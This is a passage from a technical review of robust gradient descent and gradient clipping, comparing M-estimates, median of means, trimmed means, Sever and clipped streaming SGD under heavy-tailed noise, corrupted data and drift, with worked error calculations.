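At a failure rate of 1 in 20, the plain average has the better guarantee, but the M-estimate has the better one at the very low failure rates that gradient descent needs. Training a model with 100 weights for 100 steps relies on 10,000 separate estimates. To keep the chance of any failure below 5%, the learner can allow each estimate a failure rate of only five in a million. At that rate, the guarantee is 447 for the average and 10.8 for the M-estimate.

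### From gradient error to excess risk

Excess risk is the expected loss at the final weights minus the lowest expected loss that any weights can achieve. To bound it, Holland and Ikeda assume that the weights stay in a bounded region and that the variance of every gradient coordinate is at most V throughout the region. They also assume that the loss is convex and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most λ. If the expected loss has curvature of at least κ, then after T steps of size α, with probability at least 1 − δ,

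excess risk ≤ λ (1 − αβ)ᵀ D₀² + 4λ ε̃² / (β² n)

Here β = 2κλ/(κ + λ), D₀ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and ε̃/√n bounds the gradient error at every step. Both the preprint and the journal version print ε̃ in this theorem, but the proof gives ε̃². The condition on the scale estimate also omits a square, comparing σ̂ rather than σ̂² with a variance.

The first part of the bound shrinks geometrically with the number of steps T. The second part falls roughly as d² log n / n and does not depend on T, so extra steps do not worsen the bound. One factor of d arises because the errors of d coordinates add up. The other arises from reusing the same data at each step. After the first step the weights depend on the examples, so the proof has to control the gradient error at every point of the region at once. Using fresh examples from a stream at each step would avoid this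 second factor, but each estimate would then use far fewer examples.

The result is weaker without a lower bound on the curvature. The gradient error is then multiplied by (1 + λα)ᵀ − 1, which grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the learner has to stop early.

All these bounds also depend on how accurate σ̂ is. Holland and Ikeda assume that it stays within fixed factors of the true standard deviation but do not prove that step 2 achieves this.

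### Experiments without poison

Holland and Ikeda first tested linear regression with two weights, 500 examples and standard normal inputs, and averaged the results over 250 trials. The noise was either normal with standard deviation 20 or log-normal and shifted to have mean zero. The log-normal noise was skewed and heavy-tailed, with a standard deviation of about 21, so the two kinds of noise differed mainly in shape.

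Robust and plain gradient descent performed almost identically under normal noise, but under log-normal noise the robust method found better weights and its results varied less between trials. The gap widened as the noise grew. Continuing to iterate after convergence did little harm to the robust method but more to the plain one.

The robust method also performed better from bad starting weights when the noise was heavy-tailed. This is puzzling because plain gradient descent on this kind of problem eventually reaches the same solution from any start. The runs may have ended before converging, or differences between the random samples may explain the result.

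Holland and Ikeda then varied the sample size from 10 to 640. Under heavy tails, the robust method's advantage was clearest on small samples. With 500 examples and between 2 and 128 weights, it beat plain gradient descent in every heavy-tailed case and matched it under normal noise. In high dimensions, the robust method kept improving for more iterations than the plain one, which soon stopped.

In 2015, Brownlees and colleagues proposed using Catoni's idea to estimate the expected loss robustly and then minimising that estimate. This requires one robust estimate per set of weights instead of d, but the estimated loss has no explicit formula and need not be convex, even when the original loss is. Holland and Ikeda minimised it with a standard conjugate gradient routine and compared the results with their own robust gradient descent, which they limited to 25 iterations. The two methods performed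 similarly in low dimensions and under normal noise. With up to 64 weights and heavy tails, robust gradient descent was much more accurate and much faster, though a better optimiser for the estimated loss might narrow that gap.

A larger set of regression tests covered 25 noise distributions, most of them at 15 noise levels. The competitors included least squares, the absolute loss and several methods that average within blocks of data. With five weights and between 12 and 122 examples, robust gradient descent performed almost as well as least squares where least squares is optimal, and remained stable under heavy-tailed noise, where least squares performed badly. Its error hardly changed as the number of weights rose from 5 to 40 with six examples per weight. The competitors were more sensitive, especially under skewed heavy-tailed noise.

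These tests are easier than they look because the inputs were symmetric around zero and independent of the noise. The gradients at the true weights are therefore symmetric even when the noise is skewed, so truncating them causes little bias. An intercept, whose input is always 1, would be a harder test. The log-normal noise above has a median about 3.6 below its mean, so truncating too strongly would bias the estimated intercept.

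On real data, Holland and Ikeda trained linear classifiers on small images (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and protein comparisons. They used random batches of 5 to 20 examples and in some runs applied the M-estimate to only 100 randomly chosen coordinates. Every method could compute 20 gradients per training example in total. Robust gradient descent was competitive with the best settings of two standard stochastic methods on the images and digits, and clearly better on the protein data, which had only 2000 training examples. None of the experiments included poisoned examples.

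### How one value can inflate the scale

Gaïffas and Merad list Holland and Ikeda's method as having no guaranteed robustness to outliers, and their experiments confirmed the weakness. The calculations below use the method's formulas to diagnose this weakness more precisely. They are not results from either paper.

The first weakness is the pivot, because a single bad gradient can move it. If 99 gradients come from a standard normal distribution and one bad gradient has size x, the average moves to about x/100, so for large x every clean gradient lies about x/100 from the pivot. Solving the χ equation then gives σ̂ ≈ 0.014x, which is 14 instead of 1 when x = 1000. The function χ limits the bad gradient's own contribution to the scale estimate, but it doesn't stop that gradient from moving the pivot and so increasing the contributions of the clean gradients.

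The inflated scale raises s, which lets the bad gradient influence the estimate more. Using the median as the pivot prevents this. The estimates below are for a true mean of 0 and δ = 0.05, ignoring random fluctuations in the clean gradients.

| Estimate | Bad value 1000 | Bad value 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10 | 10,000 |
| M-estimate, average as pivot | 1.2 | 1,160 |
| M-estimate, median as pivot | 0.08 | 0.08 |

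With the average as pivot, the M-estimate reduces the damage by a factor of about nine, but the damage still grows in proportion to the bad value. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, the same as for the plain average.

A dispersion scale can break down by growing without limit, so that no values are truncated, or by falling to zero, so that almost every value counts as large. With the median as pivot, each infinitely distant value contributes 1 to the average fraction in the χ equation. That average must equal c, so a finite solution exists as long as the distant values make up less than c, or about 34%, of the data. The scale falls to zero if more than 66% of the values are identical.

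The median absolute deviation is less sensitive to large values. It is the median distance of the values from their median, multiplied by 1.483 to match the standard deviation of normal data. Bad values can make it infinite only if they form at least half the data, but a smaller fraction can still distort it by a bounded amount. If 10% of the values are infinitely large and the rest are standard normal, the median absolute deviation is about 1.14, while the χ equation with the median as pivot gives about 1.3.

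The median absolute deviation can fail as a scale when many gradients are exactly zero. In a linear spam filter, the weight for a rare word has a zero gradient for every message that doesn't contain the word. If more than half the gradients are zero, the median and the median absolute deviation are both zero. The truncation level is then zero too, and the weight stops updating. The learner needs a minimum scale, or a scale computed only from messages that contain the word. Holland and Ikeda avoid this problem by using the average as the pivot, since it is nonzero once a few gradients are.

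### Why more data can weaken the protection

Repairing the scale leaves another problem, which comes from the factor √n in the truncation level. Suppose 10% of the gradients are infinitely large and positive, the rest lie at 0, and the learner somehow knows the correct scale of 1. Each bad gradient pulls with its full strength, so θ settles where

0.9 ψ(θ/s) = 0.1 × π/2

The solution is θ = 0.175 s. The error grows with √n because s does. A normal spread in the clean gradients would change the following results by at most about 5%.

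| Examples n | s for δ = 0.05 | Shift | Shift with s = 1/√0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 16.5 | 2.9 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 52 | 9.1 | 0.55 |

So a larger dataset makes the estimate worse, although its breakdown point is now high. The breakdown point measures only whether the error stays finite for a given dataset, so it doesn't rule out an error of nine scales.

Letting s grow makes sense for heavy tails, because genuine extreme values average out as data accumulate and the learner can truncate less to avoid bias. But a fixed share of bad gradients does not average out, and if they all lie 10 scales to the right, the plain average shifts by 1. At n = 10,000 the M-estimate shifts by almost as much, because a gradient at 10 is far below the truncation level of 52.

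Adding contamination to the earlier error bound suggests a better rule. If a share ε of the gradients is bad, their pull adds a term of order ε s. The total error, apart from constants, is then

σ²/s + s log(2/δ)/n + ε s

and the best choice is

s = σ / √(ε + log(2/δ)/n)

With ε = 0, this is Holland and Ikeda's formula. With ε > 0, its value levels off at σ/√ε as n grows. For ε = 0.1 that is 3.2σ, which gives the constant shift of 0.55 in the table. The learner needs an upper bound on ε, and if that bound is too high, truncation removes useful information from skewed gradients.

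Some error of order σ√ε is unavoidable if the only assumption about clean data is a limit on the variance. For example, 90% of the values could be 0 and 10% could be 3.16. If they are all genuine, the variance is 0.9 and the true mean is 0.316. But the values at 3.16 could be poisoned, and the true mean could be 0. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.158 in one of them.

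Stronger assumptions allow a smaller error. If the clean values are symmetric, a learner can truncate almost completely and use the median. With standard normal clean values and 10% of the data at infinity, the median shifts by only 0.14.

### Block averages and trimming

Other methods tolerate outliers without estimating a scale. Median of means divides the n gradients at random into K blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the block averages. If fewer than half the blocks contain an outlier, the outliers cannot push the result arbitrarily far.

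Gaïffas and Merad prove an error bound of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n) when the number of blocks K is about 18 log(1/δ) and there are at most K/12 outliers. For a failure rate of 1%, this means 83 blocks and at most six outliers, regardless of the dataset's size. To withstand a fixed share ε of outliers, K has to grow with n. If 10% of examples are bad, each block must contain fewer than five examples for the guarantee to hold however the bad ones are spread across blocks. The error is then of order σ√ε, as with the revised M-estimate.

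The trimmed mean adapts more directly to a share of outliers. In the version that Gaïffas and Merad analyse, half the gradients determine a low and a high quantile, and the other half provide the average after the algorithm moves every value outside those limits to the nearest limit. If an adversary controls a share η of the data, the error in one coordinate is at most

7σ √(4η + 6 log(4/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1% contamination and unlimited data, this gives 1.4σ. Like median of means, the method needs a tuning parameter that reflects the amount of contamination, but it doesn't need the variance.

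Both methods were also faster than Holland and Ikeda's estimate in Gaïffas and Merad's timing tests. They took about ten times as long as a plain average, while Holland and Ikeda's estimate took about fifty times as long because it solves two equations iteratively. All of these times grow in proportion to n.

### Errors that add up across coordinates

Treating each coordinate separately takes little computation, but small errors in many coordinates can add up to a large one. Suppose a clean gradient has 100 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and scale 1, so its length is about 10. An attacker sends gradients that equal 1 in every coordinate, so their length is also 10. No coordinate looks unusual, but the poisoned gradients all point in the same direction. If they form 10% of the data, they shift the average by 0.1 in each coordinate. The combined shift has length 1 with 100 coordinates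 and length 10 with 10,000.

The attack is easy to see along the direction that the poisoned gradients share. With 100 coordinates, clean gradients have a scale of 1 in that direction, while every poisoned one lies at 10. *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact in an estimator for Huber's contamination model, building on earlier work by Lai and colleagues. The algorithm first discards gross outliers. It then splits the space into two halves, one containing the directions in which the remaining gradients vary most and the other containing the rest. In the half with little variation, the poisoned gradients can't have moved the average far, so the algorithm uses the plain average. It repeats the procedure on the other half until one dimension remains.

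With unlimited data, the error is of order √(ε log d) times the largest standard deviation in any direction. The trimmed mean's error over the whole gradient is of order √(ηd). At d = 10,000, √d is 100 and √(log d) is about 3.

The algorithm has a better dependence on dimension, but it repeatedly decomposes large matrices, and Gaïffas and Merad consider it impractical even for moderately high dimensions. It assumes that the gradients have bounded fourth moments, and its finite-sample bound becomes small only when n is large compared with ε d² log d. It also requires ε as an input. Prasad and colleagues suggest running it with several values of ε and choosing among the results with a pairwise tournament on held-out data. In their tests, this worked about as well as using the true value.

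Prasad and colleagues tested linear regression with 10% contamination and 1000 examples per weight. The bad examples had inputs about d times as large as the clean ones and answers set to 0, so they had the kind of high leverage that defeats Huber's loss. As the dimension increased, the error of their method stayed near 0.1, while the errors of all the competitors grew, including that of Huber's loss. The method also reconstructed partly covered photographs of faces with an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction. But gradient descent converged more slowly as contamination increased, and at a high enough level it never left its starting point.

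For heavy tails without contamination, the same paper uses a version of median of means that works on the whole gradient vector. It averages the gradients within blocks, then takes the geometric median of the block averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. The number of blocks is 1 + 3.5 log(1/δ), rounded down. At δ = 0.005 this gives 19 blocks, so a dataset of 30 examples leaves one or two in each. Holland and Ikeda identify small samples as the main weakness of block methods.

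*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) also searches for a suspicious direction, but after training instead of at every step. It fits the model in the usual way, computes each example's gradient at the fitted weights and subtracts the average gradient. It then finds the direction in which these differences vary most and scores each example by the square of its difference along that direction. It removes high-scoring examples, refits the model and repeats until the variation is acceptably low.

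Their guarantee covers an adversary who inspects the dataset and replaces a share ε of it. If the clean gradients have standard deviation at most σ in every direction, then with probability 9/10 the average clean gradient at the final weights has length of order σ√ε, plus any error from the fitting. The bound doesn't grow with the dimension, but the amount of data required does.

On a spam dataset with 1% poisoned examples, Sever had a test error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other outlier detectors and 3% without poison. On a drug design dataset with 10% corruption, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data. In these experiments, Sever removed a fixed fraction of examples in each of a fixed number of rounds, which is a simpler rule than the one the theorem covers.

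The table shows how these methods behave when an unknown part of the data is arbitrary. It gives the errors without constants, for unlimited data whose clean part has bounded variance.

| Gradient estimate | Error with a bad share η | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | unlimited | one pass over the gradients |
| M-estimate, average as pivot | unlimited | about 50 times the plain average |
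| Median of means, by coordinate | √(ηd), if K grows with n | about 10 times the plain average |
| Trimmed mean, by coordinate | √(ηd) | about 10 times the plain average |
| Recursive estimator for Huber contamination | √(η log d) | repeated matrix decompositions at every step |
| Sever | √η | repeated training, one main direction per round |

### Cheaper and faster descent

Gaïffas and Merad reduce the computation needed for robust estimation by updating one weight at a time. Their method estimates one coordinate of the gradient, immediately changes the corresponding weight, and then moves to another coordinate. It stores the current prediction for every example, so each update needs only one column of the input data. With n examples and d weights, a full cycle therefore takes on the order of nd operations, the same order as one ordinary gradient step.

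Their method works with the M-estimate, the median of means or the trimmed mean. With Holland and Ikeda's estimate, it was considerably faster and more accurate than the original full-gradient version. They suggest that this is because the next update can correct an error in one coordinate immediately, whereas a full step combines d errors. They admit that their theory hardly explains the gain. The bound for coordinate descent still depends on dimension because the errors of all the coordinates add up.

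Another approach is to take fewer steps. Marchis and Loh (2025), in *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*, combine the geometric median of means with Nesterov's momentum, which uses the previous two sets of weights to choose the next. When the expected loss is smooth and curved in every direction, momentum reduces the number of steps by only a constant factor, because plain gradient descent already needs about log n steps.

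They found that acceleration helps the Frank–Wolfe method more, which moves the weights towards an extreme point of the permitted region instead of straight down the gradient. For heavy-tailed linear regression with few weights, acceleration cuts the number of steps from about n^(1/3) to about n^(1/5) and improves the error bound from n^(−1/6) to n^(−1/5), ignoring logarithms. Gradient descent with the same gradient estimate still has a better bound in the comparable setting, n^(−1/2).

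### What changes with a small batch

An online learner may have only a few new gradients at each update. With one gradient, the solution to the equation in step 4 is θ = g₁, whatever s is, and with two it is their midpoint. Truncation therefore has no effect in Holland and Ikeda's method on batches of one or two. The median has the same problem, since the median of two values is usually taken as their midpoint. A learner with one example per update must compare the gradient with something outside the batch, such as a clipping threshold.

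A batch of ten allows some truncation, but a single outlier can greatly inflate the estimated scale. If nine gradients are 0 and one is 1000, their average is 100. With that average as pivot and δ = 0.05, σ̂ is 163 and the M-estimate is 45, so the outlier still shifts the estimate nearly half as far as it shifts the average. If the learner knew that the correct scale was 1, the M-estimate would be 0.29.

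Small batches also make truncation stronger in ordinary use. For δ = 0.05, s is 1.6 scales with ten examples and 11.6 scales with 500. The random errors of plain batch averages tend to cancel over many updates, but truncation bias does not, because when a coordinate has skewed gradients, the bias pushes the weight in the same wrong direction with every batch. The error bound does not cover the smallest batches either, since it requires at least 12 examples at δ = 0.05 even with C = 1/2 and a perfect scale.

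One remedy is to compute the median and the median absolute deviation from a buffer of recent gradients. In a buffer of 200, at least 100 entries would have to be bad before the scale could grow without limit. If 10% of the stream is bad and the bad examples arrive at random, this is practically impossible. But an attacker who can send 100 examples in a row could control the scale, even if those examples are a tiny share of the whole stream.

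The buffer also reacts slowly to real change. When the true answer jumps, correct new gradients look like outliers until they fill about half the buffer. A shorter buffer adapts sooner, but an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples to control it. Gradients are usually large early in training, when predictions are poor, so a buffer that still contains them sets the truncation level too high for the improved model.

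## Clipping gradients one example at a time

Batch estimates cannot truncate a single gradient, so a learner that updates after every example needs another method. It also has little memory, usually enough for the weights and a few other vectors of the same length. In *Heavy-tailed Streaming Statistical Estimation*, Tsai, Prasad and colleagues (2022) explain why the usual batch estimators are unsuitable for streaming data. Methods that search for directions of unusual variation need several passes over stored data. A running median fits in memory, but on skewed data it converges to the median instead of the mean. Median of means must wait for each block to fill before updating. Tsai and colleagues instead clip each gradient as it arrives.

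### The clipped update

Clipping shortens a gradient g to the threshold length c if it is longer than that, and leaves it alone otherwise:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η min(1, c/‖gₜ‖) gₜ

Clipping multiplies each example's gradient g by the truncation factor min(1, c/‖g‖). With c = 5, a gradient of length 1000 is multiplied by 0.005. For any c, no update is longer than ηc, where η is the learning rate.

When a learner estimates a single value under the squared loss, the gradient is the error, so clipping it at c is the same as using Huber's loss with threshold c. The two differ when the learner has inputs, because clipping also limits the effect of the inputs. In the earlier regression example, an input of 1000 moved the weight by 134.5 under Huber's loss. With the same threshold and step size, clipping limits the move to 0.1345.

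Clipping multiplies the whole gradient by one factor, which preserves its direction but can lose useful information. If a broken sensor adds 1000 to one coordinate of an otherwise ordinary gradient, clipping shrinks the correct coordinates along with the corrupted one.

### Bias and sensitivity

A small threshold limits the damage from a bad example but also reduces the influence of genuine extreme values. Suppose that 99% of clean observations are 0 and 1% are 100, so the true mean is 1. With a threshold c below 99, the weight w settles where 0.99 w = 0.01 c, apart from small fluctuations. It ends at 0.10 with c = 10 and at 0.51 with c = 50, and reaches the true mean only if c is at least 99. But with c = 99 and a step size of 0.1, one false observation can move the weight by 9.9, compared with 1 when c = 10. If the clean gradients are symmetric, clipping doesn't cause this bias, and a small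 threshold only slows learning.

Tsai and colleagues rely on a general version of this trade-off. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient noise, and suppose the true average gradient has length at most c/2. Then the bias from clipping is at most 4σ²/c, while the random part of a clipped gradient can be as long as 2c. Raising c therefore reduces the bias but allows larger random deviations. The condition on the true gradient matters because clipping slows the learner even without noise if c is less than that gradient's length.

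### Rates for heavy-tailed streams

Tsai and colleagues assume that the expected loss is smooth and has a curvature of at least m in every direction. The gradient variance must be finite, but it may grow with the squared distance from the best weights, up to a·distance² + b. Linear regression needs this allowance, because errors in the weights add to the noise in the gradient. The step size is 1/(m(t + γ)), where γ is a delay that keeps early steps short, and the threshold is proportional to √N for a stream of N examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final distance from the best weights is at most of order

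γD₁/(N + γ) + (1/m) √( b log(2/δ) / (N + γ) )

where D₁ is the initial distance. The first part comes from the starting point and fades quickly. The second has the usual 1/√N rate, and it depends on the failure rate only through a logarithm.

A threshold that grows with √N truncates very lightly, and it works because the steps shrink. With N = 10,000, c = 100, m = 1 and no delay, an extreme gradient moves the weights by 0.01 in the last round but by 10 in round 10. The delay reduces these early moves but loosens the bound. For estimating a mean with δ = 0.05, the theorem sets the delay γ to 532, and with its constant of 100, the bound falls below the initial distance only after more than 52,000 examples.

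In practice the method did much better than that. Tsai and colleagues estimated means in 256 dimensions from 1024 heavy-tailed examples, with no delay, in each of 50,000 runs. The 99.9th percentile of the error was more than ten times the average for plain gradient descent, but similar to the average for the clipped learner. Streaming versions of median of means performed much worse on average. To choose the threshold without storing data, the researchers ran several candidates side by side and compared their predictions on the last 20% of the stream, scoring each example before learning from it.

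In *Near-Optimal Streaming Heavy-Tailed Statistical Estimation with Clipped SGD*, Das, Nagaraj and colleagues (2024) prove a better rate for the same algorithm. Like Tsai and colleagues, they assume only that the gradient noise has finite variance, and their main result also needs a smooth expected loss that curves in every direction. The improvement is in how the error depends jointly on dimension and confidence. If the gradient noise has variance 1 in each of d directions, the squared error is as follows, without constants or the effect of the starting point.

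| Guarantee | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues | d log(1/δ) / T |
| Das and colleagues | (d + √d log(log T/δ)) / T |
| Best possible | (d + log(1/δ)) / T |

With 10,000 weights, a million examples and a failure rate of one in a million, the error is 3.7 times the best possible in the first row and 1.08 times in the second. Das and colleagues also cover convex losses without a lower bound on curvature, such as the logistic loss and the absolute loss. For these losses, the guarantee applies to the average of all the weights, and the excess loss falls like 1/√T. Neither analysis covers corrupted examples or a moving target.

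### Heavy tails, drift and corruption together

Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*, allow all three difficulties at once. Each round starts with a clean example from a distribution that may differ from the previous round's, and an adversary may replace that example with anything. The adversary sees past examples and the current one, but not future ones, and chooses which rounds to corrupt. This choice makes it stronger than an adversary whose rounds are picked at random, and lets the model cover real faults, which tend to come in bunches.

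In each round, the learner receives an example, updates its weights, and is scored by the distance between its weights and the correct weights for that round. Regret is the sum of these distances over all rounds, including corrupted ones. Two numbers describe the difficulty of a stream of length T: the drift Φ, which is the total distance the correct weights move, and the number Λ of corrupted rounds.

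The expected loss must be smooth, with curvature of at least a known constant m. The correct weights must lie in a known region of diameter D, where the true gradient has length at most a known constant G. The noise must have finite variance, but the learner doesn't need to know it. With step size 1/(m T^α) and threshold 2G T^(α/3), the regret has three parts. The table omits constants, logarithms and the dependence on m, G and the noise variance.

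| Source | Regret | With α = 1/2 | For a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | T^(4α/3) Φ + T^(1/2 + 5α/6) √Φ | T^(2/3) Φ + T^(11/12) √Φ | 10,000 Φ + 316,000 √Φ |
| Noise | T^(1 − α/3) | T^(5/6) | 100,000 |
| Corruption | T^(3α/2) Λ √D | T^(3/4) Λ √D | 31,600 Λ √D |

A larger α means shorter steps, which average out more noise but follow drift more slowly and take longer to undo corruption. Over a million rounds, a regret of a million is an average error of 1. For D = 1, the guarantee is therefore useful only if there are fewer than about 32 corrupted rounds and the correct weights move less than about 10 in total. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy put the tolerable drift at T^(1/3), or 100 here, but with that much drift the √Φ term alone is over three million.

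The corruption term seems far too large for isolated bad examples. In a noiseless stream with one weight and the squared loss, a corrupted gradient moves the clipped learner's weight by at most ηc. The error then shrinks by a factor of 1 − η in each round, so the resulting errors sum to about c, whatever the step size. For a million rounds and α = 1/2, c is 20G, far less than 31,600.

If the noise has thin tails and a known bound, the threshold can be set just high enough that clean gradients are almost never clipped. With α = 2/3, the noise term then falls to T^(2/3) and each corrupted round adds T^(1/3), up to the same omitted factors. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(1/3) is 100.

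No algorithm can avoid a regret proportional to ΛD. To prove this, Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy compare two noiseless streams. In the first, the true value is 0, but the adversary makes the first Λ observations equal D. In the second, the true value is D and nothing is corrupt. The first Λ rounds look the same to the learner, so its regret is at least ΛD/4 in at least one of the streams. This bound holds even without drift. Because it grows with D, the theorem needs a bounded region when the adversary can choose its rounds. Learners without such a region need other kinds of guarantee.

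### Why the step size cannot shrink like 1/t

On a stationary stream, a step size of 1/t gives the best rates for losses with curvature, because it averages all the examples. Under drift it can fail completely, even without noise or corruption. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy construct an example in which the learner starts at 0 and the target starts at 1. In round t, the learner moves 1/t towards the target, and the target then moves 1/t further away, so the gap is 1 again when the next round starts. Over a million rounds, the target travels only about 14 units, but the learner's total error is almost a million. A constant step of 0.1 would keep the total error below 140.

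A constant step has the opposite weakness, since it never averages the noise away. With η = 0.1, the weight keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation about 0.23 times that of the observations. A step of T^(−α), with α strictly between 0 and 1, is a compromise that stays constant within a stream but is smaller for longer streams. If T is unknown, the learner can start with a guess of 1 and double the guess whenever the stream exceeds it, resetting the step and threshold each time. This adds only logarithmic factors to the regret.

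The experiments mostly test this choice of step size. The synthetic tests ran for 10,000 rounds in 256 dimensions, with heavy-tailed noise and 100 evenly spaced corruptions. The best α fell as drift increased, as the theory predicts. But the corruptions in the mean-estimation test were mild, because each corrupted observation was 0, the starting value of the true mean. The regression test was harder, with corrupted inputs centred on 100.

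They also used three real datasets. On 45,312 electricity market records, α near 0.5 gave the fewest classification errors. On 130,065 records from a particle physics experiment, a constant step was best, but all the examples of one class came before all those of the other, so a learner that repeats the latest answer is almost always right. The third dataset had 11,811 slowly rotating images of handwritten digits, in order from zeros to nines, with about 5% of the images taken from the wrong class. The task was for a small neural network to detect these images, and α near 0.5 again worked best. The threshold was fixed in each test, so the results show that the step size matters but not how much clipping helped.

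### Sharper results for corruption or drift alone

Results from 2026 give much tighter answers when only one of the two problems is present. Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, consider a fixed target and an adversary who inspects each clean gradient and replaces up to q of the T gradients. For a smooth convex loss and noise with variance at most σ², the excess loss of the final weights is of order

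LR² (q + ℓ)/T + σR √( (q + ℓ)/T )

where L is the smoothness constant, R is a known bound on the initial distance and ℓ = log(8/δ). The method does not require a bounded region. Jiang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order σR √(q/T), unless LR² is smaller still, so the second term has the best possible dependence on q.

The clipping threshold is the larger of 4LR and σ √(T/(q + ℓ)). If the adversary controls a fixed share ε of the gradients, the second term levels off at σ/√ε instead of growing with the length of the stream. The same scaling balanced bias against contamination in the batch M-estimate. The learner has to know σ and a bound on q beforehand. Its step size falls steadily to almost zero, so it could not follow a target that moves late in the stream.

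For drift without corruption, *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Aggarwal, 2026) determines the best possible expected regret up to constant factors and achieves it without clipping. Its algorithm runs several learners that restart at different intervals, and gives more weight to those that have done well. Shorter intervals suit faster drift. Each learner uses AdaGrad to set its step size from the gradients since its last restart.

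This does not make clipping unnecessary, because the result concerns the average over many runs. In Aggarwal's high-confidence version, when the variance is finite, the noise term grows by a factor of 1/√δ, where δ is the failure rate. For a failure rate of one in a million, that factor is 1000. *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed* (Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues, 2024) proves that unclipped AdaGrad can perform badly at high confidence and that clipping fixes this. Aggarwal also assumes that the noise averages zero, an assumption an attacker can violate. A 2025 analysis of clipped descent by Yang and colleagues, which Aggarwal summarises, gives high-confidence bounds under drift, but it does not cover corruption either.

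### Tracking the threshold

All these thresholds depend on quantities that a learner rarely knows, and a constant threshold is also awkward because gradients shrink as predictions improve. Merad and Gaïffas (2023), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping*, found that constant thresholds could make linear regression very slow when it started far from the solution. Their learner stores the lengths of the most recent gradients and clips at a chosen quantile p of those lengths, so p = 0.5 clips at the median.

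The theory uses the quantile of the clean gradients at the current weights, which a learner cannot observe. It assumes a smooth loss with curvature, a constant step size and a probability η that each gradient is corrupt. If η is small enough for the problem and the gradient variance is finite, the weights settle into fluctuating around the best weights at a distance of order √η. This dependence on η is the best possible, but the distance also tends to grow with the square root of the dimension.

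Corrupt gradients in the buffer shift the quantile. If a share η of the entries is extremely long, the p-quantile of the buffer is the p/(1 − η) quantile of the clean entries. With 10% corruption, p = 0.5 corresponds to the clean 0.56 quantile and p = 0.8 to 0.89, but above p = 0.9 an attacker can make the threshold arbitrarily large. Merad and Gaïffas therefore advise keeping p below about 1 − 2η. Very short corrupt gradients lower the threshold. If 10% of the entries are zero and p = 0.1, the threshold is zero and learning stops. This matters in practice because values of p between 0.1 and 0.2 worked best in their experiments on losses with curvature.

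Clipping at a fixed quantile can also leave a bias that persists however small the step size. In the earlier stream with 99% zeros and 1% hundreds, the median gradient length is |w| when w is near the true mean of 1. Clipping at the median therefore shortens the gradient from a 100 to the same length as the gradient from a 0, and the learner converges to 0 instead of 1. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives another example of lasting bias and shows that a suitable schedule for the quantile and the step size restores nearly optimal rates, even for non-convex losses.

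The threshold can be updated without storing a buffer. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019) tracks a quantile with online gradient descent, using only whether each gradient is longer than the current threshold. For the median, a multiplicative version with a step of 0.1 raises the threshold by about 5% after a longer gradient and lowers it by about 5% after a shorter one. Another option is a moving average that gives the newest length a weight of, say, 1%. *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms* (2026) tests a moving average and a sliding-window quantile for gradients in matrix form, and finds that both work well without a hand-tuned threshold.

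These trackers respond very differently to bad data. The table shows the tracked scale after false gradients of length 1000, when gradients normally have length 1. The last column gives the time each scale takes to reach 9 after the normal length rises to 10.

| Tracker | After 1 false gradient | After 100 in a row | Rounds to reach 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the last 200 | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Moving average, 1% weight | 11 | 634 | 219 |
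| Moving average, lengths capped at 3 times the scale | 1.02 | 7.2 | 250 |
| Multiplicative median rule | 1.05 | 148 | 44 |

The plain moving average is a poor choice because one false gradient inflates it elevenfold, and it then needs about 230 rounds to return to within 1 of its old value. Capping each gradient's length before averaging solves that problem but slows adaptation, and the scale grows without limit if more than a third of the gradients are long enough to hit the cap. One more false gradient would raise the buffer's median from 1 to 1000.

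Normalised gradient descent needs no clipping threshold because it divides every gradient by its length, so each update has length η. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) cites a result that this method handles heavy tails optimally in non-convex problems without an extra parameter to tune. But a learner that estimates a single value this way, with one observation per update, is using the absolute loss, which leads it to the median instead of the mean.

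### When the true value really changes

A genuine change produces the same large gradients as an attack. In the earlier example of a jump from 0 to 10, with a step size of 0.1, the unclipped learner came within 1 of the new value in 22 rounds. With c = 1, the weight moves by at most 0.1 per round, so the clipped learner needs 90 rounds. Its errors over the whole recovery add up to about 510, compared with 100 for the unclipped learner.

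The next table compares this delay with the protection it provides. In the last column, the true value stays at 0 while an attacker sends 20 consecutive observations, each equal to 10.

| Rule | Rounds to come within 1 after a real jump | Displacement after 20 false observations |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 22 | 8.8 |
| Clipping, c = 5 | 26 | 8.3 |
| Clipping, c = 2 | 47 | 4.0 |
| Clipping, c = 1 | 90 | 2.0 |
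| Clipping, multiplicative median rule starting at 1 | 41 | 3.5 |
| Skipping errors above 1 | never | 0 |

The tracked threshold does slightly better than c = 2 in both columns. It stays low at first and rises only if the large gradients continue. A median over 200 rounds would not help here, because the learner with c = 1 recovers before that median moves.

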